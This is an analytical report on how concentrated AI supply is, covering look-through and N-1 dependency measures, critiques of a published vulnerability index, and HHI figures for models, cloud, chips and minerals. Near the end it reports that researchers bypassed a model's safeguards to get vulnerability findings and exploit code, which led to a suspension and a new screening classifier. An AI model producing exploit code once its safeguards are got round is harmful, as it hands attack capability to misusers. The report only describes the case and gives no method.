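"Look-through index" here means a concentration index calculated on the suppliers behind a user's direct suppliers. The term follows *Hidden Exposure* (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023), which compared the "face value" of American industry's exposure to foreign suppliers with its "look-through" exposure. If an American carmaker buys a part from Canada, the face-value measure counts only Canada. The look-through measure also counts the countries that supplied the Canadian factory, the countries that supplied those suppliers, and so on. *Hidden Exposure* traced these chains with input-output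 tables, which record what each industry in each country buys from every other.

Measured this way, China was the most important foreign supplier to more than 90% of American manufacturing sectors by 2018, according to the summary in Brookings' *Hidden exposure* (2023). Baldwin and colleagues caution that more than 80% of American industry's inputs still came from within the country, so the overall exposure was modest. They also caution that input-output tables leave out how easily a buyer can switch suppliers. American textile makers use many Chinese materials, for example, but several other countries could supply them. An AI user's look-through index also leaves out how easily the user can switch providers.

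Real providers often use several clouds, as Anthropic does. The insurer can record this in a matrix, with a row for each provider and a column for each place where the models run:

| Provider | Share of insurer's tasks | North Cloud | South Cloud | Own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
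| Insurer's look-through share | 100% | 45% | 45% | 10% |

The bottom row comes from a weighted sum:

sⱼ = Σ wᵢ mᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is provider i's share of the insurer's tasks, and mᵢⱼ is the share of provider i's work that runs on cloud j. North Cloud's share of the insurer's tasks is therefore 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45. The cloud HHI falls from 0.54 to 0.42, which is equivalent to 2.4 equal-sized suppliers, because A and B no longer rely on North Cloud alone.

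A second matrix, linking clouds to chip designers, would extend the calculation by one layer. Multiplying the two matrices assumes that the insurer's tasks run on each cloud's average mix of chips, which may be badly wrong. If half of South Cloud's machines use the second designer's chips, the calculation assigns 22.5% of the insurer's tasks to those chips. The true figure could be from zero to 45%, depending on which machines A, B and C rent.

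Shares can also misstate the loss from a failure. Suppose A checks every customer's password on North Cloud. If North Cloud fails, A stops completely, including the quarter of its work on South Cloud, and the insurer loses 55% of its tasks instead of 45%. If A could instead move everything to South Cloud within minutes, the insurer would lose only the 15% that B runs on North Cloud. To measure dependency, an analyst should fill the matrix with the fraction of each provider's service that would stop if a given cloud failed, even though the rows may then not add up to 100%.

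A formula from network research, called constraint, does something similar. It adds a supplier's indirect share to its direct share before squaring. Opsahl and Newton (2015) describe it in *Credit risk and companies' inter-organizational networks* as an alternative to the HHI, which ignores concentration that arises through other companies. If half of Provider B's service turned out to run on A's model, A would count for 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.55, while B would still count for 0.30. The total would rise from 0.30 to 0.44. Half of B's share is counted twice, which suits a measure of dependency because that half would stop if either A or B failed.

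Opsahl and Newton did not calculate constraint for the 676 companies in their study because they would have needed the supplier lists of every supplier. They had data on about 100,000 business relationships, but values for only 37% of them. AI users know even less about their suppliers' own suppliers. In the 2026 British survey of about 100 firms, only 24% said they understood their third-party AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports these figures in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). A firm in that position could fill in the first column of the matrix but would have to guess much of the rest.

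### How quickly must the user switch?

A cloud failure can stop an AI service within seconds, but a stoppage at a chip factory hurts users only when existing machines wear out or demand outgrows them. The insurer's chip HHI of 0.82 therefore matters a great deal over several years but little in a one-day emergency, unless the fault is in the chips. A new factory for the most advanced chips costs more than $20 billion and takes three to five years to build, according to *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025).

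The Financial Stability Board suggests that authorities collect estimates of how long it takes, and how much it costs, to switch between AI services. It found little evidence that they were examining this in any depth. The N-1 test from gas regulation offers a way to use such estimates, since it compares what remains after the largest failure with peak demand. A version for AI could be:

N-1 = (capacity available by the deadline − capacity lost in the largest failure) / peak demand × 100%

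Suppose the insurer's peak is 100 tasks a minute, on the morning after a storm. Its contracts let it send each provider up to 50% more tasks than usual, so the limits are 60 tasks a minute for A, 45 for B, 30 for C and 15 for D. If A fails, the other three can handle 90 tasks a minute, or 90% of the peak, so the insurer fails the test. It would pass if it could cut demand to 90 by postponing 10 tasks a minute, such as routine letters.

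If A and B both run entirely on North Cloud, as in the simpler version of the example, the largest failure is losing that cloud. This leaves only C and D, which together can handle 45 tasks a minute. The shared cloud corresponds to the shared compressor station in the gas example.

The result also depends on the deadline. Suppose the insurer has tested its instructions for A's tasks on B's model but has made no other preparations. Within the first hour, B can work at its limit of 45, but C and D can only continue with their normal 20 and 10, so the result is 75%. After a month of testing, it rises to 90%.

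These calculations assume that the other providers have idle machines. One insurer's contract limits don't show what would happen if every customer of Provider A switched at once. If all insurers split their work in the same way and each provider has only 10% more capacity than it normally uses, B, C and D can supply 66 of every 100 tasks the sector needs, even if every insurer's contract allows for more.

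| Assumption | Result if Provider A fails | Result if North Cloud fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every provider honours its contract limit, and the insurer has a month to switch | 90% | 45% |
| The insurer has an hour, and has tested only the move from A to B | 75% | 30% |
| All insurers switch at once, and providers have 10% to spare | 66% | 33% |

Spare machines in another region may not be able to take over the work. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) warns against treating computing power as interchangeable, because power supply, cooling, network delays and reliability all limit where work can move. An insurer that must keep medical records in its own country also could not count machines abroad as spare capacity. An N-1 result for AI should therefore be reported as a range, and calculating its lower end requires information that only the providers have.

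### How different are the four providers?

The Rao-Stirling index accounts for disparity, which is how much the suppliers differ. Unlike the gas example, this one counts each pair of providers in both directions, so the score is easy to compare with the HHI. If the insurer's four providers have nothing in common, every disparity is 1 and the score is 1 minus the HHI, or 0.70. If every disparity is 0.4, the score drops to 0.28. Dividing 1 by (1 minus the score) gives an effective number of suppliers, which falls from 3.3 in the first case to 1.4 in the second.

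No table of disparities exists for AI providers, so an analyst has to construct them from the features that matter for the failure in question. For a cloud outage, two providers could have a disparity of 0 if they share a cloud and 1 if they do not. With A and B on North Cloud, the insurer's Rao-Stirling index is 0.46, which is 1 minus its cloud HHI of 0.54. The same method for chips gives 0.18, which is 1 minus its chip HHI of 0.82. The Rao-Stirling index is therefore 1 minus the look-through index when each pair of suppliers shares either everything that matters or nothing.

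This is a reason not to average the features. If the analyst gives equal weight to the model company, the cloud and the chip designer, the insurer scores 0.45, which looks moderate even though 90% of the work depends on one designer's chips. A separate figure for each layer shows where the problem is. For faults in the answers themselves, the useful disparity is how rarely two models make the same mistakes, which researchers can find out only by testing the models.

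### A published index for the AI industry

Pirrone and colleagues combined many features in one number, the Artificial Intelligence Industrial Vulnerability Index, which they revised in 2026. It measures how exposed the production of frontier models is to shortages. It does not measure what a user would lose, because existing models can keep running when the production of new ones stops.

The index covers five inputs: computing hardware, energy, capital, talent and data. It is based on the O-Ring theory of production, which the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 and named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this theory, when a product depends on many parts or tasks, a failure in one can ruin the whole product. Similarly, a data centre full of chips is useless without power.

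Each input has a vulnerability score between 0 and 1, calculated from two to four indicators. The compute score is 0.85. Half its weight goes to Taiwan's 92% share of the most advanced chipmaking capacity, and the other half goes to the square roots of two HHIs, which are 0.71 for chip factories and 0.87 for AI chip designers. The square root of the HHI is Hirschman's original 1945 index. Capital scores 0.53, talent 0.54 and data 0.29.

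Energy has the highest score, 0.90, but the reasoning behind it doesn't fully justify so high a score. Pirrone and colleagues compared the growth of AI's energy use, 15% a year, with that of world energy production, 4% a year. Their rules give the maximum score of 1 whenever AI's use grows faster, and they treat carbon emissions the same way. An industry that used a thousandth of the world's electricity would also score 1 if it grew that fast. The indicator shows pressure on supply but doesn't measure how large a shortage would be.

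The three researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to gather data for the 15 indicators from company reports, academic papers, analysts' notes and news. They chose it after trials in which Gemini 3 Pro often cited sources that did not exist and DeepSeek V3.2 sometimes made calculation errors. Claude ran at least three searches for each indicator, and people then checked every result against the original source. The work covered 66 sources and six model developers, with data up to 30 November 2025. It took about 40 hours, instead of an estimated 200 or more by hand. The checks protect against invented facts but cannot fill gaps in what private companies disclose. The team had little confidence in its figure for the concentration of elite researchers, which it estimated partly from salaries.

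The formula for the whole index is:

Index = 1 − Π (1 − Vᵢ)^αᵢ

Vᵢ is the vulnerability of input i, αᵢ is its weight, and Π is the product over all five inputs. The weights sum to 1, with 0.40 for compute, 0.30 for energy, 0.15 for capital, 0.10 for talent and 0.05 for data. Pirrone and colleagues report a result of 0.82, which they call extreme vulnerability. Putting their published scores into the formula gives 0.81. With equal weights, they report 0.55, but the published scores give 0.59.

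The formula fits the O-Ring theory only when an input is completely missing. That input's vulnerability is then 1, so the product is zero and the index reaches its maximum. But if 99% of the training data disappeared while the other four inputs were perfectly secure, the index would be only 0.21. Pirrone and colleagues write that output collapses once any input falls below a minimum, yet their formula contains no such minimum.

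This happens because the weights add up to 1, which makes the formula a weighted geometric mean, a kind of average in which plenty of one input partly makes up for a shortage of another. Kremer multiplied the quality of every task without such weights, so small weaknesses accumulate. If five inputs are each 90% secure, Kremer's method gives 0.9⁵ = 0.59, or a vulnerability of 0.41, while the published formula gives 0.10. With the actual scores, Kremer's method gives a vulnerability of 0.998. A strict weakest-link rule, which counts only the scarcest input, gives 0.90, the score for energy.

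Pirrone and colleagues also recalculated the index without the two indicators they trusted least. One was energy efficiency, which has a weight of only 0.10 in the energy score. Without it, the energy score becomes 1, and so does the whole index. They conclude that this strengthens their findings. Read literally, an index of 1 means that nobody can produce a frontier model, but six developers had released new ones in the preceding months. More likely, the energy indicators reach their maximum long before a power shortage would stop production.

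Pirrone and colleagues also tested the result against measurement error by varying every indicator at random by up to 20%, which gave a range from 0.76 to 0.87. The choice of weights matters more, as the drop to 0.55 shows. They had the language model suggest weights under their supervision, and they consider these weights preliminary until a panel of experts has reviewed them. For now, the compute indicators are more informative than the total because they refer to identifiable companies and places.

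### Where the comparison with energy breaks down

The N-1 formula can add up capacities because gas from one pipeline heats a house as well as gas from another. But AI models differ in quality, and the difference depends on the task. If tests showed that C's model handled A's claims too badly to use, C's 10 spare tasks a minute would not count, and the insurer's result after a failure at A would fall from 90% to 80%.

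A provider can also replace the model behind a product name overnight. The insurer's shares and HHI would stay the same, but the new model might interpret the same instructions differently. A gas company that changed its fuel without warning would break its contracts and damage boilers. The test results that justify counting one AI provider as a substitute for another go out of date whenever either provider's model changes.

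Gas is used up when it is burned, but anyone who holds a model's weights can run copies of it on as many machines as they have. An analyst therefore needs to calculate the HHI for models as well as for the companies that run them. For example, a hundred companies could offer the same open-weight model, each with 1% of the work. The HHI for the companies would be 0.01, close to the lowest possible, and losing one of them would hardly matter. But the HHI for the models would be 1, and any flaw in the weights would be in every copy.

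Storage also works differently for AI. Only users who hold a model's weights can store it, and they still need a machine to run it. Pirrone and colleagues point out that nobody can stockpile computing capacity as they would a mineral. If the insurer buys a server that can run an open-weight model at 15 tasks a minute, its result rises from 90% to 105% for a failure of Provider A, and from 45% to 60% for a failure of North Cloud. Unlike a gas store, the server will not run out after a month, but it cannot save unused capacity from quiet days for the morning after a storm.

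The politics of oil are a closer analogy for the situation of AI buyers than the physical properties of fuel. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare the companies selling "sovereign AI" to governments with the American and British oil companies in the 20th-century Middle East. They admit that the comparison is imperfect. Oil companies signed contracts to reach a resource under the host country, whereas AI companies offer to supply a resource that they say any country can produce. Governments are now the buyers rather than the suppliers, although they still provide land and electricity for sovereign AI.

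The history of oil shows that formal ownership can differ from control. New contracts in the 1970s gave producing countries more authority on paper, but countries that could not examine what the oil companies were doing had little real power over those companies. Earlier in the century, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, answered repeated disputes with Iran by proposing formulas for calculating royalties. Drawing on research by Shafiee, Yew and colleagues argue that the formulas helped the company compromise over money while keeping questions about British control of the oil out of the negotiations.

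A dependency index could have the same effect. If a government measures its AI sovereignty by the computing power on its territory, it can improve its score immediately by paying an American company to build a data centre there. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell for this purpose, and finds that these offerings can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data. But the buyers remain "structurally dependent" on these companies "for the long-term", according to a passage from the analysis quoted in CIO Dive.

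An index based on who operates the machines, updates their software and designs the next chips would hardly change after such a purchase. Yew and colleagues recommend that governments also measure how much technology the seller transfers to the buyer. None of the energy indices measures this transfer, although it affects how long the buyer would need to replace the seller.

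## How concentrated is each layer of AI supply today?

According to Akimitsu's comparison of the whole AI stack, concentration is lowest among companies that sell AI models and highest among suppliers of chipmaking equipment and raw materials. The comparison uses the HHI, the sum of squared supplier shares, on a scale that runs to 10,000. Use of AI models scores 1,149, equivalent to 8.7 suppliers of equal size. Cloud computing scores 1,410 (7.1 suppliers), chip-design software 2,030 (4.9), and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an accelerator, 4,174 (2.4). Advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, scores 8,100 (1.2). Gallium production scores 9,804, and extreme-ultraviolet lithography scores the maximum, 10,000.

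### How firm are these figures?

Market reports often name the largest suppliers and combine the rest. Akimitsu calculates a concentration index by adding the squares of the named shares, leaving out the combined remainder as if countless tiny companies held it. Any other split would raise the index, so the result is a minimum.

The missing detail matters little for cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 63% of the market. Their squared shares add up to at least 1,323, the total if each had 21%, so all other companies contribute at most 87 points to the published index of 1,410. If four equal companies shared the other 37%, they would contribute 342 points, and the index would still be below 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

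SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the entire market for high-bandwidth memory. The largest of the three has about 57%, and the index of 4,174 implies that the other two have about 22% and 21%.

Akimitsu gives no HHI for AI accelerators, but reports that one company supplies about 86% of them. Squaring that share gives a minimum HHI of about 7,400. If a single competitor made all the rest, the HHI would be about 7,590, so the other suppliers' shares hardly affect the result. Pirrone and colleagues give AI chip designers a score of 0.87, and squaring it gives an HHI of about 7,570. This falls within the same range, although both results may rest on similar estimates of Nvidia's share.

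The same method gives only a wide range for silicon wafers. Five companies supply 90% of them, so the index would be at least 1,620 if their shares were equal, and about 6,120 if one had 78% and the other four had 3% each.

Akimitsu also gives each figure one of four confidence ratings:

- "Measured" figures come from a direct count or an official statistic, such as the U.S. Geological Survey's data on gallium.
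- "Derived" figures are calculations from measured ones.
- "Modeled" figures are estimates with stated assumptions, such as an industry body's shares for cobalt refining.
- "Proxy" figures stand in for missing data. Cloud revenue, for example, stands in for installed computing capacity.

These ratings describe where a number came from but give no margin of error. The error could be large for cloud computing. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* cites research that put the three largest cloud companies' share of the world market at 74% in 2023. That share implies an HHI of at least 1,825, just above the American threshold, whereas Akimitsu's figure for 2025 is well below it. The market could have changed, or the two sources could define it differently.

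Lithography scores 10,000 for concentration because Akimitsu defines the market as extreme-ultraviolet scanners, which only ASML makes. The score would be lower if the market included all lithography machines. Akimitsu defends the narrow definition by arguing that each market is a single production step for which buyers have no substitute.

### Ore, mines and refineries

For minerals, Akimitsu uses the shares of countries instead of companies. The index rises at every stage from the ground to the refinery:

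| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining or processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's graphite reserves and about a quarter of its rare-earth reserves, but produces almost none of either. Geology therefore explains only part of the concentration, and the rest comes from where companies built mines and refineries.

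Producers recover gallium as a by-product when they refine bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared, and China now makes about 99% of the world's supply. It began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

Gallium and lithography have almost the same HHI, but a buyer is much more likely to find another supplier of gallium within a few years than of lithography machines. Western companies refine about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium in it, though they could start recovering it by adding equipment to existing plants. A competitor to ASML would have to develop one of the most complicated machines in industry.

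### Does the low figure for AI models hold up?

The score of 1,149 for AI models comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter's own traffic is spread over many model developers. On 20 July 2026 the largest had 19% of it, and no other reached 16%. Even if five others had just under 16% each, the index would be only about 1,640.

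But OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI use. It does not handle requests that companies send directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, conversations in ChatGPT, requests through a cloud such as Azure, or the use of open-weight models on an organization's own server, such as a hospital's. Its users are also probably less tied to one supplier than most, because people use a routing service to compare models or switch between them.

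The popularity of Chinese models on OpenRouter also suggests that its users are unusual. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of its activity and American models 33%. In the Cambridge survey of financial firms, 76% used OpenAI's models and 15% used DeepSeek's. The two sources measure different things, and DeepSeek is one of several Chinese developers, but financial firms appear to choose very different models from OpenRouter's users.

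Akimitsu calls the figure a proxy and a snapshot of one platform. It is a minimum for OpenRouter, but AI use in general could be more or less concentrated.

### An estimate from revenue

Company revenue also includes direct sales, so we can use it to check the OpenRouter figure. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), which draws on the company's filing for its stock-market listing. OpenAI had $10 billion, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), but that figure is less certain because it comes from an unnamed person.

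The largest gap in the revenue data is for Google. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives no separate revenue for Gemini, Google's family of models. It puts Google Cloud's revenue at $30.71 billion for the same quarter, but that figure includes rented machines and other services as well as AI models.

The illustrative calculations below use reported revenue for Anthropic and OpenAI, and several assumed values for Google and for all other model companies combined. As in Akimitsu's method, they do not square the combined share of those other companies.

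| Assumed quarterly revenue from AI models | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and all others: nothing | 63% | 37% | 0% | 5,340 | 1.9 |
| Google $5 billion, others $3 billion | 49% | 29% | 14% | 3,380 | 3.0 |
| Google $15 billion, others $10 billion | 33% | 19% | 29% | 2,270 | 4.4 |
| All Google Cloud revenue, others $3 billion | 28% | 16% | 51% | 3,610 | 2.8 |

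The results are between two and five times the OpenRouter figure, and all are above 1,800. The smaller companies would together need to earn at least $15 billion a quarter to bring the index down to 1,800, whatever Google earns from its models. They would need almost $28 billion, more than Anthropic and OpenAI earned together, to bring it down to 1,149.

Revenue on that scale seems unlikely. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* suggests that other start-ups earn little by comparison. If the two companies still had 89% of start-up revenue in the third quarter, all other start-ups together had about $3.3 billion. That figure excludes large established companies such as Meta and Alibaba, but they would have to earn almost $12 billion a quarter from models to bring the index down to 1,800, which is more than OpenAI's total revenue.

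Accounting differences exaggerate Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI. Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share in some channels, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors also notes in *Anthropic, First Read* (2026) that Anthropic reports cloud sales in full.

About half of Anthropic's sales go through Amazon's and Google's clouds. If Amazon and Google kept a quarter of the money from those sales, Anthropic's comparable revenue would be about $15 billion, and the index in the second row of the table would fall from 3,380 to about 3,210. The accounting difference therefore affects the index much less than Google's missing figure does.

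Revenue is also a biased measure of dependency. It gives extra weight to expensive models and none to open-weight models that users run themselves. About half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, who may lose little if their chatbot stops for a day. Google's chief executive says its Gemini app has a billion users, but a revenue index leaves out those who pay nothing for it.

The leading company can also change quickly while concentration stays high. A year earlier, Anthropic had quarterly revenue of $1.4 billion. 凤凰网's report that OpenAI's revenue grew about 2.6-fold over the same year implies that OpenAI then had about $3.8 billion. OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined revenue fell from 73% to 37% as Anthropic overtook it, but an HHI calculated for these two companies alone would have fallen only from about 6,090 to 5,340.

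The OECD found similar turnover in quality and price. The number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight over three years, and models usually kept that position for only a few months. A new customer benefits more from this competition than a hospital that has approved only one model does.

### Where does the published revenue index come from?

ThinkTech's *Vendor Concentration* gives a revenue HHI of about 2,900 to 3,100 for the most capable AI models, and says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have about 90% of the revenue. Its reference list contains an American government page on the HHI, an American risk-management framework and the EU's AI Act, none of which would contain revenue shares for AI companies.

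The same 90% appears in Dataku's *Three Companies Now Control 90% of Frontier Inference* (2026), a pseudonymous blog post that is probably ThinkTech's source. The post calculates an HHI of 2,984, in the middle of ThinkTech's range. It assigns 42% of revenue to OpenAI, 28% to Anthropic, 20% to Google and 10% to three others. The blogger says these shares are personal estimates based on developer surveys, prices and usage limits.

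The estimates look doubtful even for May 2026, when the blogger made the comparison. The post lists GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 among the current leading models, although OpenAI and Anthropic had each released several newer ones by then. It also puts OpenAI well ahead of Anthropic in sales to software developers, but in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's total revenue was $11.6 billion and OpenAI's was about $6.7 billion. Excluding consumer subscriptions would probably have widened Anthropic's lead, because so much of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers.

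The blog's result is close to some estimates based on reported revenue, but it doesn't independently support them. Calculating the HHI for a market with three large sellers and a few small ones will usually give around 3,000, even if the shares are guesses or the companies are ranked in the wrong order.

### Companies or countries?

Akimitsu counted releases of frontier models using a database of notable AI models kept by Epoch AI, a research group. The HHI by developer was about 490 in 2025, equivalent to about 20 developers with equal numbers of releases. The HHI by country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. Many companies can therefore make frontier models, but most of them are in the United States or China.

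The 2026 figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models released by the end of July. If each model belongs to one country, an index of 5,539 means the models must be split 16, six and one among three countries. Moving two models from the country with 16 to the country with six would lower the index to about 4,930.

The last full year, 2025, is a better guide. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 frontier models and American organisations released 68, which gives an index of at least 4,040. Concentration by country therefore rose after 2023, but by less than the 2026 figure suggests.

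A count of releases gives a minor model the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users. It shows who can produce frontier models, and so where a user might find a replacement, but not which models people rely on now.

The choice between companies and countries also affects Akimitsu's main finding, that concentration rises steeply towards the raw materials. Akimitsu measures concentration by company for models, cloud and chips, but by country for minerals. The table below recalculates the other layers by the country where each company has its headquarters. For memory, it combines the shares of SK Hynix and Samsung because both are South Korean.

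| Layer | HHI by company | HHI by country |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025 | 490 | at least 4,040 |
| Cloud | 1,410 | at least 3,970 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | about 6,600 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | at least 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Concentration also rises towards chipmaking equipment when measured by country, but far less steeply than when measured by company. Lithography scores about 20 times as high as models by company, and about 2.5 times as high by country. A government that fears export restrictions has reason to use the country scores, whereas a hospital that fears a technical fault or a bankruptcy should use the company scores.

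Neither column shows which country dominates. Usage on OpenRouter gives an HHI by country of about 5,450, with China first and the United States second. An index based on revenue would also be high, but with the United States far ahead. A European ministry planning for American restrictions on AI exports would draw opposite conclusions from the two rankings, even if the scores were identical.

### Counting relationships

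Cen and colleagues studied concentration through the links between organisations. They began with 36 large model providers, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Nvidia, and searched Google month by month for the providers' deals and partnerships. The search produced more than 13,000 documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to record who supplied, financed or worked with whom in these documents.

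This produced about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after removing those that appeared only once or twice. The team checked 50 extracted relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full. Of the other five, four had sources that could no longer be checked and one had the wrong status.

The researchers calculated the HHI from established links between companies, using each company's share of these links in place of its share of sales. On the scale from 0 to 1, computing and hardware scored 0.054, equivalent to 18 companies with equal shares. Models scored 0.036 (28 companies), data 0.026 and investment 0.012. This order agrees with Akimitsu's finding that hardware is more concentrated than models.

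These values can't be compared with those for sales. A $10 billion cloud contract and a small company's trial of a chatbot each count as one relationship in a given month. A relationship counts again each month that newspapers write about it. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, appear together in all 48 months. If both parties to a relationship receive credit for it, no company's share can exceed half. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show higher concentration.

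The starting list of 36 companies also affects the result. A search for "Nvidia" and "partnership" will mostly find relationships that involve Nvidia, while a company not on the list appears only if it dealt with a listed company or featured in the same documents. The researchers treat the score for models, equivalent to 28 equal companies, as a sign of good coverage because it is below 36. But the score could just as well result from searching for 36 names.

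Their data are more useful for showing who supplies whom. They used SpringRank, a method that treats each supply relationship as a spring pulling the supplier one level above its customer, and finds the positions that minimise the total strain. Chip and infrastructure suppliers came out furthest upstream. The chipmaker TSMC scored highest (1.60), followed by the chip designer Groq (1.41) and the data-centre company Crusoe (1.25). Government buyers were furthest downstream, with American federal agencies at −0.70.

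ASML supplies TSMC with scanners but does not have one of the six highest scores. The search started from model developers, so it may have found too few documents about chipmaking equipment. SpringRank also measures only a company's position in the supply chain, so a small supplier with many competitors can rank above one whose customers could not replace it.

Cen and colleagues report that the Gini coefficient, the share of relationships held by the top 10% of companies, and 1/HHI all trended roughly upward between December 2022 and June 2026. They conclude that concentration is rising. But 1/HHI is the effective number of companies, so its rise means that concentration is falling by that measure.

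The measures can move in these directions together when many small companies join a network. Suppose a network has ten companies, two with 30% of the relationships each and eight with 5% each. Its effective number is 5, and the top 10%, a single company, has 30%. Later the network has 100 companies, four with 20% each and 96 sharing the remaining 20%. The effective number has risen to 6.2, but the top 10% now has 81%, mainly because it consists of ten companies instead of one.

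Because the number of companies in the real network also grew over the period, the reported trends show that relationships became less equal, but not that users came to rely on fewer large companies. The effective number is a better measure of dependency, and it suggests that dependency fell slightly.

### Who owns the computing power?

The market for accelerators is much more concentrated among sellers than among Nvidia's direct customers. *Your AI supplier's concentration risk is your risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that Nvidia's three largest direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue in the first half of its financial year. The squares of these shares add up to 650. No other direct customer can account for more than 13%, so the HHI for all of Nvidia's direct customers is at most about 1,340.

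Some direct customers build the chips into servers and sell them on, so they are not the final owners. Two of these customers could supply the same cloud company, which would make ownership more concentrated than sales. The sales figures also leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

Spending suggests that AI supply has a small group of owners. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Not all of that money goes into AI, but few other companies could spend even a fraction as much. The OECD also estimates that AI investment in the United States in 2025 was more than twice that of other OECD countries.

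American companies also operate many data centres abroad, so the computing power on American territory is only part of what they control.

Even the largest model developers depend on these owners. Anthropic's operating costs rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, and it made an operating loss. Nolan reports that the company mainly blamed computing power bought under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. An index of model companies would not reflect this cost pressure because the sellers of computing power are in another layer.

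### The main figures compared

All values below are on the scale that runs to 10,000.

| Layer | Measure | Value | Date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Releases by developer | about 490 | 2025 | Counts minor and widely used models equally |
| Models | Releases by country | 5,539 | January to July 2026 | Covers only 23 models |
| Models | Usage by developer | 1,149 | 20 July 2026 | Misses all traffic outside OpenRouter |
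| Models | Estimate from company revenue | 2,270 to 5,340 | July to September 2026 | Google's revenue from models is unknown |
| Models | Documented relationships between companies | 360 | November 2022 to October 2026 | Ignores the size of each deal |
| Cloud | Revenue by company | 1,410 | 2025 | Includes much computing unrelated to AI |
| Computing and hardware | Documented relationships between companies | 540 | November 2022 to October 2026 | Ignores the size of each deal |
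| AI accelerators | Estimate from the leader's 86% share | at least 7,400 | 2025 | Relies on analysts' estimates of one share |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia's revenue by direct customer | 650 to 1,340 | First half of Nvidia's financial year | Some customers resell the chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | Market share by company | 4,174 | 2025 | Shares change from quarter to quarter |
| Advanced packaging | Market share by company | 8,100 | 2025 | Relies on analysts' estimates of one share |
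| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Market share by company | 10,000 | July 2026 | The market definition includes only one company's product |
| Gallium | Production by country | 9,804 | 2025 | Does not show how quickly other countries could start production |

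## What happens when a large provider stops serving?

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On Friday 12 June, the company switched both off for every customer because of an order from the US government.

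According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time and took effect immediately. The export control barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone that evening.

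Customers therefore had no notice, though Anthropic may have had some. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests from the administration to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

Officials acted after researchers at Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's investors and main suppliers, found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. In response to their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same.

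Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, about 19 days after the order. Customers who bought the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer.

The restored service was also slightly different. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Anthropic passes those to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Until 7 July, most subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they needed separate credits.

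### What customers could use instead

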